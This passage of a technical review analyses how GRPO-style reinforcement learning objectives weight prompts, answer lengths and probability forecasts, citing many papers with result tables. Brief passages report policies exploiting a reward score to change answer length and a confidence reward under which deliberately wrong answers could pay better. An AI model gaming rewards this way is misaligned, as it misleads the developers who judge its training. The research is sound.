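A developer can also change the weights by sampling some prompts more often than others. Drawing a prompt twice as often doubles its weight in the expected update, so any rule for selecting prompts by difficulty defines an objective. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026) state this as a general result in *Prompts Live on an Arc* and use it to design a curriculum for GRPO.

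They measure difficulty by $\psi = \arcsin\sqrt p$, which runs from 0 to $\pi/2$. A rise in $p$ from 5% to 6% changes $\psi$ by the same amount as a rise from 50% to 52.2%. GRPO's large-group update is $2\nabla\psi$ for every prompt, so its weighting is U-shaped in $p$ but flat in $\psi$. With finite groups, the weight falls near both ends, where most groups are all correct or all wrong. An estimate of $\psi$ from a given number of answers also has about the same error at any difficulty, which makes it easier to track many prompts.

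Their method, ARCUS, keeps a running estimate of $\psi$ for each prompt and mostly draws prompts whose estimates are near a target value. It sets the target at the hardest level where the predicted share of mixed groups is within three percentage points of the best achievable, and lets the target move only slowly. ARCUS does not change the GRPO update. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 300 updates, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

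| Method | Average accuracy | Answers generated, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, prompts drawn uniformly | 34.8% | 1.00 |
| GRPO with DAPO's filter | 36.5% | 2.94 |
| ARCUS, no extra sampling | 37.0% | 1.00 |
| ARCUS | 37.6% | 1.25 |

Across the three models that Okonkwo and colleagues trained, ARCUS gained 2.8 to 2.9 points over GRPO and generated 48% to 57% fewer answers than DAPO's filter. Much of the gain probably comes from avoiding unanimous groups, since DAPO's filter gained 1.7 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model without changing GRPO's objective. The best earlier method that picks prompts without extra sampling reached 36.3%, 0.7 points below ARCUS with equal compute. This 0.7-point difference is a better guide to what the arcsine scale and the moving target add.

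## Length bias: how much each token counts

The third operation, the factor $1/|y_i|$, averages the loss over each answer's tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, training pushes down the probability of each token in the short answer with a weight of 0.01 and each token in the long one with a weight of 0.001. For correct answers of the same lengths with an advantage of +1, training pushes the probabilities up with the same weights.

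| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per token, correct answer | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Weight per token, wrong answer | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, call this a response-level length bias. The policy learns to favour short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones, because long wrong answers get the smallest penalty per token.

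### What the division adds to the reward

Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, works out the expected update exactly. Let $T$ be an answer's length, $R$ its reward and $b$ a fixed baseline. Dividing by length turns the expected update into

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{R}{T}\right] - b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\right]$$

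This is the gradient that training would follow if each answer's reward were $(R-b)/T$. Schwab studies methods that sample one answer per prompt, but the same algebra applies to a group of answers to one prompt. With centred advantages, $b$ becomes the success rate $p$ and the whole expression is multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. At a success rate of 0.25, the effective reward $(R-p)/T$ is +0.0075 for a correct answer of 100 tokens and +0.00075 for one of 1,000 tokens. For a wrong answer, it is −0.0025 at 100 tokens and −0.00025 at 1,000.

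The second term in the formula makes the baseline part of the objective. A baseline normally only reduces noise, but after dividing by length $T$, a different baseline changes the expected update whenever the policy can change its average $1/T$. Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and two answers, one with 1 token and the other with 10, both get zero reward. Their weights are −0.5 and −0.05, so training shifts probability to the longer answer although neither is better. GRPO avoids this particular case because the advantages are all zero when every answer in a group gets the same reward, but methods with a fixed or batch-wide baseline do not.

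The table alone doesn't show how much the division changes answer length under GRPO. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so correct and wrong answers carry the same total weight at every success rate. If correct and wrong answers have the same distribution of lengths, and a single mechanism in the policy sets the length of both, the push towards shorter correct answers exactly cancels the push towards longer wrong ones.

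The effects of right and wrong answers on length stop cancelling when the policy's length distribution can depend on whether an answer is going well or badly. That is plausible in a language model, because each token depends on the text before it, and that text is different when a solution has gone wrong. Suppose a policy first gets on a right or a wrong track, then stops after either 100 or 1,000 tokens with equal probability. Training with length division makes long answers less likely on the right track and more likely on the wrong one, by the same amount. The average length then rises if the success rate is below one half and falls if it is above.

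*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same dependence on accuracy but considers the effect on GRPO "not very significant", since the contributions of positive and negative samples are generally balanced. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio per answer and clips whole answers. GSPO clips many more tokens than GRPO, which can upset the balance.

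The division can also shorten outputs overall. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model whose output gets longer as it reports more objects in an image. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, and the division gave their tokens extra weight. This pushed the model to report fewer objects, when crowded scenes require it to report more. The developers therefore divided by a constant instead.

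### The Dr. GRPO experiments

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides the loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate, instead of by each answer's length. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with a pass/fail reward, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, and evaluated both versions on five mathematics benchmarks.

Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose, but when the reward began to level off, only GRPO's kept growing. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. Liu and colleagues describe the gain as better token efficiency rather than better reasoning. They saw a similar contrast with Llama-3.2-3B after extra pretraining on mathematics. GRPO raised both the model's accuracy and the length of its answers, which could have given the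 impression that long reasoning had emerged.

Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the length divisor. The extra weight that GRPO gives to very hard and very easy prompts could affect length too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of Dr. GRPO training on eight GPUs. This is the paper's best-known result, but it is even weaker evidence about the length divisor because Liu and colleagues did not train a matching model with GRPO.

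Liu and colleagues also found that PPO implementations divide by answer length, although PPO's formula sums the loss over an answer's tokens without dividing by their number. All five open-source implementations they examined (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) did this, and the mismatch predates GRPO. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, which packs text into blocks of a fixed size, so taking the mean over tokens is the same as dividing by a constant. Answers sampled during reinforcement learning vary in length, so the same line of code weights tokens differently depending on the length of the answer they belong to.

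Two of those projects, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, had used PPO to reproduce the growth in answer length seen in DeepSeek's models. Their code included length division, so their results don't show that answers grow without it.

### Why answers grow during training

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, wrote steadily longer answers during training. DeepSeek interpreted this as the model learning to use more computation on a problem, for example by checking its work and backtracking. If longer reasoning solves more problems, an unbiased method would also lengthen answers, because the longer ones would earn more reward.

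Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that the growth in answer length is mainly a side effect of giving every token in an answer the same credit while also scaling by length. Uniform credit alone would not favour long answers. With a constant divisor in place of length, it gives the ordinary policy gradient, which on average favours a longer answer only if it earns more reward.

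Answer lengths from DeepSeek's models do not fully fit this explanation. Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero with its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 MATH questions.

| Average length in characters | Base model | R1-Zero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 |

Correct and wrong answers grew by almost the same factor. Dividing by length favours short correct answers, so it can't directly explain the eightfold increase in their length. It could explain it indirectly if the model learned to write at length on failed attempts and the habit spread to all answers. The mix of correctly answered questions also changed, because R1-Zero solved many problems that the base model had failed. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, which raises the average length of correct answers even if the model writes no more on any given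 problem.

Longer reasoning also did not always help. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of a set of questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reconsidered its work. For nearly half of the questions, answers with this self-reflection were no more accurate than answers without it. The comparison is imperfect, because a model may be more likely to reconsider when an attempt is already going badly.

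The difference in length between correct and wrong answers is poor evidence for either side, because hard problems produce both long answers and wrong ones. In a sample of 16,384 answers, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found that accuracy fell from 92% in the shortest tenth to 14% among those that reached the length limit. An answer cut off at the limit usually has no final result to check, which strengthens the association between length and error. Large changes in length can also come from the training signal alone. *Unlocking the Critic* trained models on a continuous score and varied how strongly it corrected the score's bias toward short answers. Depending on the correction, average length fell by 35% or rose by 34%, and the paper attributes both changes to the policy exploiting the reward instead of reasoning better.

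Capping answer length is another way to test a model that has learned to use long reasoning, because it should lose accuracy when its answers are cut short. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained some models on only correct answers and others on only wrong ones, using GRPO's advantages and length division, and then reduced the output limit from 32,768 tokens to 8,192. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on AIME 2024.

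| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| Both kinds of answer | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Wrong answers only | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Correct answers only | 3.8 | 1.3 |

The untrained models depended most on long outputs, followed by the models trained on wrong answers and then those trained on correct ones. The difference between the two trained groups is consistent with the length-bias account, but training probably taught every model to finish sooner because it had an 8,192-token limit. This effect may have been weaker in the wrong-answer runs because they didn't directly reward finished solutions.

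The pair of runs by Liu and colleagues is still the most informative comparison. The early growth in length also occurred under Dr. GRPO, so it cannot have come from dividing by length. The bias more plausibly explains the later growth, which occurred only under GRPO and did not improve accuracy. Separating the two causes properly would require runs that differ only in the length divisor, repeated with several random seeds. Researchers would need to track the lengths of correct and wrong answers on a fixed set of problems, including some the model could already solve before training, so that a change in the mix of solved problems could not account for the result. They could then shorten the extra reasoning and see whether accuracy falls.

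### Three ways to average

Let $T_i$ be the number of tokens in answer $i$, $G$ the group size and $L$ a constant such as the token limit. GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO give each token of answer $i$ the following weights:

| Averaging | Weight on each token |
|---|---|
| Within each answer, then over answers (GRPO) | $A_i/(G\,T_i)$ |
| Over all tokens together (DAPO) | $A_i/\sum_j T_j$ |
| By a constant (Dr. GRPO) | $A_i/(G\,L)$ |

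In a group of two correct and two wrong answers, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. The next table adds up the sizes of the token weights in each answer and gives each answer's share of the total.

| Answer | Averaged within each answer | Averaged over all tokens, or by a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 400 tokens | 25% | 9.5% |
| Correct, 800 tokens | 25% | 19.0% |
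| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 25% | 23.8% |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 25% | 47.6% |

Averaging within each answer gives all four the same total weight, so a token in the 2,000-token answer counts a fifth as much as one in the 400-token answer. The other two methods give every token the same weight, so the longest answer supplies almost half of the total. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, warns that long answers dominate the batch loss under token averaging. They also dominate it with a constant divisor.

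The sum of the token weights overstates how much more a long answer moves the parameters, because the gradients of different tokens partly cancel. Under a constant divisor, a 2,000-token answer's gradient would be five times as large as a 400-token answer's if all the token gradients pointed the same way, but only about 2.2 times as large (the square root of five) if they pointed in unrelated directions. If the loss were instead averaged within each answer, unrelated directions would make the long answer's gradient smaller than the short one's by the same factor of 2.2.

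Under a constant divisor, this dominance is part of the correct gradient. The log-probability of a long answer is a sum of more terms, and making the answer less likely means changing more of them. But this also makes updates noisier, since a few long answers can determine much of an update. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO as trading higher gradient variance for less bias. In *ΔL Normalization*, He, Luo and colleagues also say that widely varying answer lengths are a source of high variance and unstable training, and find that GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO each leave part of the problem unsolved.

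Within a single batch, DAPO's token average and Dr. GRPO's constant divisor produce updates in the same direction if the advantages are the same and the software divides by the total number of tokens in the batch. The relative size of the updates depends on the length of the answers. As answers grow from 500 to 5,000 tokens, the total token weight grows tenfold under a constant divisor but stays the same under token averaging. Liu and colleagues note that the choice of constant affects only the size of the gradient, which a developer can offset through the learning rate.

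Two training runs can both use "token-level loss" and still weight long answers differently, because token averaging depends on which tokens the software counts together. If it divides each group by that group's own token count, a prompt that needs long answers gets less weight per token than one that needs short answers. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes training a medical reasoning model, used DAPO's average because it keeps long answers from being under-penalized. Its software counted only the tokens in each local batch, the part of the batch processed at one time, so the result varied slightly with the size of that part. With one answer per local batch, the total token count is that answer's length, and token averaging is the same as GRPO's averaging.

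### Unbiased or indifferent to length

In July 2026, Ding, Zhang and colleagues published *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*. An update is unbiased if on average it follows the gradient of the expected reward, and length-invariant if an answer's influence does not depend on how many tokens it has.

A short calculation shows why they conflict. Suppose the training multiplies the contribution of an answer of length $T$ by some factor $h(T)$, so its part of the update is

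$$h(T)\,(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Longer answers contribute more terms to the sum, so $h(T)$ must fall as $T$ grows to keep them from having more influence. GRPO uses $h(T) = 1/T$. Two correct answers of different lengths earn the same reward, so the true gradient multiplies both by the same advantage. If $h$ is smaller for the longer one, the update also moves probability from the longer answer to the shorter one, which does not improve the success rate. An unbiased update needs the same $h$ for both answers, so it cannot also be length-invariant.

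The argument assumes that the policy can raise the probability of one correct answer relative to the other. According to Schwab, Ding and colleagues state such conditions explicitly as realizability assumptions, meaning assumptions about which distributions over answers the policy can represent. The conflict would disappear if all correct answers had one length and all wrong answers another. Schwab proves that the expected update then points along the true gradient, even if the two lengths are very different. Variation in length among correct answers, or among wrong ones, turns the update away from that gradient. Language models produce such variation on almost every prompt, so this condition rarely holds in practice.

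The result also concerns outcome rewards, which give one score to the whole answer. With a reliable score for each step, or a critic that assigns each token its own advantage, training could give useless tokens an advantage near zero, so padding alone would not increase a long answer's influence. A developer also may not need to weight both tokens and answers equally. A constant divisor gives every token equal weight but not every answer, which is still a reasonable meaning of neutrality.

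In an earlier paper from the same group, *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to remove the differences in length instead of correcting for them. They argue that answers of different lengths are not properly comparable, and propose building training pairs of equal length. All three ways of averaging give the same relative weights within such a pair. But a method that compares only answers of equal length cannot directly learn that a longer or shorter attempt works better.

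A biased update can still raise the success rate. To find out when it would lower it, Schwab constructs a policy with three possible answers:

| Answer | Length | Probability | Expected change in its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 10% | −0.0019 |
| Correct, short | 1 | 10% | +0.0090 |
| Correct, long | 100 | 80% | −0.0071 |

Dividing by length gives the one-step correct answer a hundred times the weight of the others. Raising its probability takes the most probability from the long correct answer, which had the most to begin with and whose logit falls further than the wrong answer's. The wrong answer becomes slightly more likely, and the expected success rate falls.

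With these probabilities, the success rate falls only if the long correct answer is at least about 33 times as long as the short one. Schwab also checked 1,176 other combinations of probabilities. The success rate fell in none of them when the length ratio was 10 or less, and in 13% of them when it was 100. Correct answers to the same mathematics problem rarely differ this much in length, but an agent's attempts might if it can either finish at once or work through dozens of steps.

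A second constructed example shows that training can move in the wrong direction early on and still finish ahead. It has three kinds of request, with a one-step solution that always works and routes of 50 to 150 steps that often fail. The average reward started at 0.855. After 512 attempts, training without length division had raised it by 0.021, while training with the division had lowered it by 0.004. After 8,192 attempts, the average reward was 0.971 with the division and 0.955 without it. Each figure averages 32 random seeds, and the run with division also finished ahead at half and double the learning rate. The division did well here because the shortest route was also the best. On tasks where success takes longer reasoning, the same preference for short solutions could hurt performance.

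### Balanced Aggregation

Counting every token equally also lets wrong answers dominate the total weight, because they are usually longer than correct ones. In the example with four answers, the two wrong ones supply 71% of the weight. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) calls this a systematic negative bias and removes it by normalizing the advantages over all tokens instead of over answers. Before rescaling, this changes the example's advantages from +1 and −1 to +1.43 and −0.57, so the 1,200 tokens in correct answers balance the 3,000 in wrong ones.

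Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call the same effect sign-length coupling. They want to keep the balance between correct and wrong answers that GRPO's averaging provides, without giving tokens in long answers so little weight. Their method averages over all tokens in the correct answers, does the same for the wrong ones, and weights each average by the number of answers behind it. With $k$ correct answers, which have $N_+$ tokens in total, and $G-k$ wrong ones, which have $N_-$, each token gets a weight of

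$$\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{A_+}{N_+}\ \text{ if correct,}\qquad \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{A_-}{N_-}\ \text{ if wrong}$$

In the example, the four answers then have 17%, 33%, 17% and 33% of the total weight. The two sides have equal weight, and within each side a longer answer counts for more.

The imbalance that this removes is not a bias in Liu and colleagues' sense. With a constant divisor, the longer wrong answers belong in the true gradient, and their extra weight does not change the update's average effect on the success rate. Huang and colleagues point out that the loss drifts well above zero under token averaging but stays near zero under the other two schemes. At the first update on a batch, the loss is minus the average advantage per token, so it is positive whenever the wrong answers are longer. This doesn't show that the gradient points the wrong way. The imbalance may still do harm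 through noise, or through the effects of net negative advantages on entropy described earlier.

Schwab's result implies another advantage of Balanced Aggregation. In a large group, the average lengths of correct and wrong answers are nearly fixed, so all correct answers get one multiplier and all wrong answers get another. The expected update on that prompt then follows the gradient of its success rate, unlike GRPO's. The method still gives less weight to prompts with long answers. It also loses this advantage when a group has only one correct answer, because $N_+$ is then that answer's length and the method divides by it, as GRPO does.

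Huang and colleagues compared the three schemes within DAPO's training method, using groups of 16 and training for 500 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with answers of up to 2,048 tokens and Qwen3-1.7B with answers of up to 8,192, each on two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark, first at the best point in training and then at the last step.

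| Model and training data | Per answer | Over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 → 34.5 | 36.0 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 → 31.7 | 35.4 → 32.9 | 34.2 → 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 → 46.1 | 48.4 → 43.5 | 48.8 → 46.4 |

They explain the results by how much the sampled answers vary in length and how much longer the wrong ones are on average. Token averaging should do better when lengths vary widely but correct and wrong answers have similar average lengths, because averaging within each answer then suppresses many long answers for little benefit. Averaging within each answer should do better when lengths vary little but wrong answers are clearly longer. They measured both properties during training and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the wider variation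 and generally the smaller gap between correct and wrong answers, while Qwen3-1.7B showed the reverse.

The accuracies fit this account only loosely. Token averaging had the higher peak accuracy in three of the four settings, including one with Qwen3-1.7B. Averaging within each answer had the higher final accuracy in three, including one with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The results may depend as much on when training stops as on the model. Two models are also too few to test a rule about length, especially since these two had different token limits.

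Balanced Aggregation had the best final accuracy in three of the four settings and the best peak accuracy in two. Its clearest gain was 2.2 points at the last step for Qwen3-1.7B on DAPO-17k. In that setting, accuracy under the other two schemes had fallen about five points from its peak, so much of the gain comes from differences in how much accuracy each run lost late in training. The three schemes' peak accuracies were within 1.4 points of each other in every setting.

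## Why standardized rewards produce overconfident forecasts

Unlike a mathematics solution, a single probability forecast can't be marked right or wrong. If a model gives an event an 80% chance and the event doesn't happen, 80% may still have been the best possible estimate. Developers therefore train forecasting models with a reward whose average is highest when the model states the true probability. Subtracting the group's mean reward keeps this property, but dividing by the group's standard deviation usually breaks it, and the model tends to learn to state probabilities close to 0% or 100%.

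### Scoring a stated probability

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, study questions with a yes/no outcome. The model states a probability $f$ that the event will happen, and the reward is the log-likelihood of what actually happens: $\ln f$ if the event occurs and $\ln(1-f)$ if it doesn't. A forecast of 99% costs 0.01 in the first case and 4.6 in the second. If the true probability is $q$, the average reward is

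$$q \ln f + (1-q)\ln(1-f)$$

which is highest at $f = q$. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Another is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), which serves as a reward with a minus sign in front.

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this. Forecasts are grouped by probability into bins, usually ten, and each bin's gap is the difference between its average forecast and the share of its events that happened. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. A model that always gives a 90% chance to events that happen 75% of the time has an error of 0.15.

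Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, since a model could forecast the average rate for every event and still be calibrated. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't (0.5 for random guessing).

### Two forecasts of the same event

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8 and a group contains two forecasts, 0.8 and 0.9.

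| | Event happens (80%) | Event doesn't happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.8 | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.500 |
| Reward for 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.545 |
| Centred advantage of 0.9 | +0.059 | −0.347 | −0.022 |
| Standardized advantage of 0.9 | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

A forecast of 0.9 scores slightly higher than the correct forecast of 0.8 when the event happens, which is 80% of the time, and much lower when it doesn't, so the correct forecast earns 0.044 more on average. Centring keeps the sizes of these differences, and training moves the model towards 0.8. With two answers, standardizing keeps only which one scored higher. That is the 0.9 forecast 80% of the time, so training reinforces it. A forecast of 0.99 would then beat 0.9 in the same way, because the higher forecast scores better whenever the event happens.

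The same thing happens in larger groups because all the answers are scored against the same outcome. When the forecasts are around 0.8, their rewards are much more spread out if the event doesn't happen. Dividing by this larger standard deviation shrinks the rare, heavy penalty that should keep the forecasts from rising.

A short calculation shows how completely the penalty loses its effect. If the forecasts in a group are close together, the reward changes almost linearly from one to the next. Standardizing then leaves only each forecast's relative position, $z_i = (f_i - \bar f)/\operatorname{std}(f_1,\dots,f_G)$. The advantage is about $z_i$ if the event happens and $-z_i$ if it doesn't, so its average is

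$$q z_i - (1-q) z_i = (2q-1)\,z_i$$

Whenever $q$ is above one half, this favours the higher forecasts, wherever the group currently lies. With centring and the log-likelihood reward, the average is instead

$$\frac{(f_i - \bar f)(q - \bar f)}{\bar f(1-\bar f)}$$

which changes sign when the average forecast passes $q$ and so pulls the forecasts back. The calculation for standardized advantages needs only a smooth proper scoring rule, so it also covers the Brier score. Bereket and Leskovec suspected that the problem extends to proper scoring rules in general, and they found the same bias when they estimated advantages under a Brier reward.

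The distortion can start small if the forecasts are widely spread. Bereket and Leskovec simulated groups of 1,000 forecasts for an event with a true probability of 0.7. When the forecasts covered the whole range evenly, standardized advantages were close to the true ones, because the rewards had the same spread whether or not the event happened. Once the forecasts gathered around 0.7, standardizing overstated the advantage of higher ones. This error grew as the forecasts rose, so each increase in overconfidence strengthens the push towards more.

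With pass/fail rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much a prompt counts but not which of its answers training favours. With forecasts, it changes which answer training favours on a single prompt, because the standard deviation depends on how the event happens to turn out. The division would do little harm if each forecast in a large group could be scored against its own independent repeat of the event, since the standard deviation would then be nearly the same each time. But an event such as an election happens only once, so every forecast in the group is scored against the same outcome. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch should avoid most of the problem, since one event's outcome hardly affects it.

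### Simulated questions and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true probability, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable preferences to choose a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on real biological data. Each question named a gene and asked how likely it was that suppressing it with CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. Strong and weak effects were equally common in the data. Each group had four answers, and the test used genes absent from training.

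| Method | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, genes | AUROC, simulated | AUROC, genes | Accuracy, simulated | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

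Accuracy counts a forecast as right if it falls on the correct side of 0.5, so exaggerating a forecast doesn't affect accuracy. In the simulation, the model trained with GRPO ended up giving the highest available forecast to every category with a true probability above 0.5 and the lowest to every other category, so its forecasts showed only which side of 0.5 each category was on. Categories above 0.5 have an average probability of about 0.75, so forecasting 0.99 for all of them is too high by about 0.24 on average, which matches the measured error.

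Dividing by the standard deviation appears to cause the overconfidence. RLOO and PPO compute their baselines differently from GRPO, yet all three were well calibrated without the division. Clipping made almost no difference in the simulation, even at a threshold strict enough to clip very often.

On the gene data, the size of GRPO's error depends partly on when it was measured. Bereket and Leskovec stopped the other three runs where their validation reward was highest. They evaluated GRPO at the same step to see where its forecasts ended up, although its validation reward had begun to fall much earlier. A developer who stopped the GRPO run earlier might have got a less overconfident model.

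Turtel, Franklin and colleagues had given the same explanation earlier in 2025, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, using a Brier reward and groups of four. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, the share was 7.9%.

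Some of these forecasts were clearly too extreme, such as a probability of zero for something that was only unlikely, though an extreme forecast isn't necessarily wrong. With the division removed, some answers mixed English and Chinese or became gibberish, so Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text. After training on a larger set of questions, their version without the division had a calibration error of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model and 0.043 for the market's prices.

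### More than two outcomes

Overconfidence is not the only possible result. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes, such as which of five candidates will win. Let $q_k$ be the probability of outcome $k$ given the evidence the model has, and let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of the rewards across the policy's forecasts if outcome $k$ occurs. They prove that in large groups, standardized training pushes the forecasts towards

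$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/(\sigma_k+\varepsilon)}{\sum_j q_j/(\sigma_j+\varepsilon)}$$

instead of $q_k$, where $\varepsilon$ is the small constant in the denominator. The two targets are the same only if $\sigma_k$ is equal for all outcomes. With centring alone, the target remains $q_k$.

If the likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations, the distorted target is sharper than the true distribution. Other patterns can make the target flatter or move probability between outcomes. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the policy's average forecast matches them. The forecasts mostly disagree about how to divide probability between A and B, so under a log-likelihood reward the standard deviations might be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. The target is then about 0.63, 0.16 and 0.21. Training would roughly double the probability of C and halve that of B, although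 the average forecast was already right.

The target moves as the forecasts change, so the formula gives the direction of the next update, not where training ends. The formula also assumes all forecasts in a group are based on the same evidence, but Ye and colleagues train an agent that searches the news and reads articles before it forecasts, so each attempt may find different evidence.

They subtract the group mean from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation, use groups of 16, and reward the agent with the negative Brier score. To test leaving out the division, they trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without it and evaluated both versions on 230 later Polymarket events. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Training on the Brier reward gave a score of 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. Training on a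 log-likelihood reward gave 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

Invalid forecasts account for part of the first gap. In the Brier-reward run with the division, 121 of 3,188 forecasts were invalid and received the worst possible score, compared with three in the run without it. Excluding them reduces the gap from 0.09 to about 0.04. In the log-likelihood runs, invalid forecasts were rare under both methods, so excluding them leaves the gap at about 0.09. Ye and colleagues traced the damage mainly to poor calibration, which in their runs took the form of overconfidence.

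### Confidence in answers that are right or wrong

A model can be unsure whether its answer is correct even when the question has a fixed answer. Developers can ask the model to state a confidence after each answer and score that number as a forecast of whether the answer is correct.

When a model states its confidence in its own answers, the mechanism applies only in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong, because those answers share an outcome, as forecasts of one event do. In a mixed group, the stated confidences are scored against different outcomes, but the rewards are all divided by the same standard deviation, so the division doesn't shrink the penalty for confident mistakes relative to the other rewards. For example, if a model gives the same answer each time it tries a given question, every group is all right or all wrong. If it is right on 80% of such questions, standardizing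 favours a stated confidence above 80%, just as it favoured the forecast of 0.9.

*EmoCaliber* (2025) provides the most direct test. It describes a model that names the emotion an image conveys and states its confidence. The reward was one point for a correct label plus a score for the stated confidence. The table shows the average Brier score of the stated confidence, multiplied by 100, after training with each combination. It was 20.5 before this training stage.

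| Confidence reward | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| Log-likelihood | 34.1 | 20.0 |

Accuracy stayed between 61.4% and 62.5% in all four runs. Removing the division prevented overconfidence under the log-likelihood reward but barely helped under the Brier reward. The paper suggests that the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes too lightly. That may have contributed, but a Brier reward with plain centring should still favour honest confidence, so the division cannot be the only cause of overconfidence in these runs.

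In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same combination of correctness and Brier rewards, but without dividing by the standard deviation. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require combining facts from several passages, the model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. This comparison shows the value of rewarding honest confidence, but it doesn't test the effect of the division, which they dropped because it might hinder learning from extreme errors.

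Damani and colleagues also warn against the log-likelihood reward, which worked in *EmoCaliber*. With one point for a correct answer, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns $0.5 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.19$ on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Under the Brier reward, the honest answer earns 0.25 and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0. *EmoCaliber*'s accuracy didn't fall, so its model apparently did not learn to answer wrongly on purpose.

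Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, to reduce difficulty bias, and report better results. However, they mainly reward a model for stating a confidence that matches how consistently it gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is true. Consistency is a property of the model, not a chance event, so the gain may come more from changing how prompts are weighted than from no longer shrinking rare penalties.

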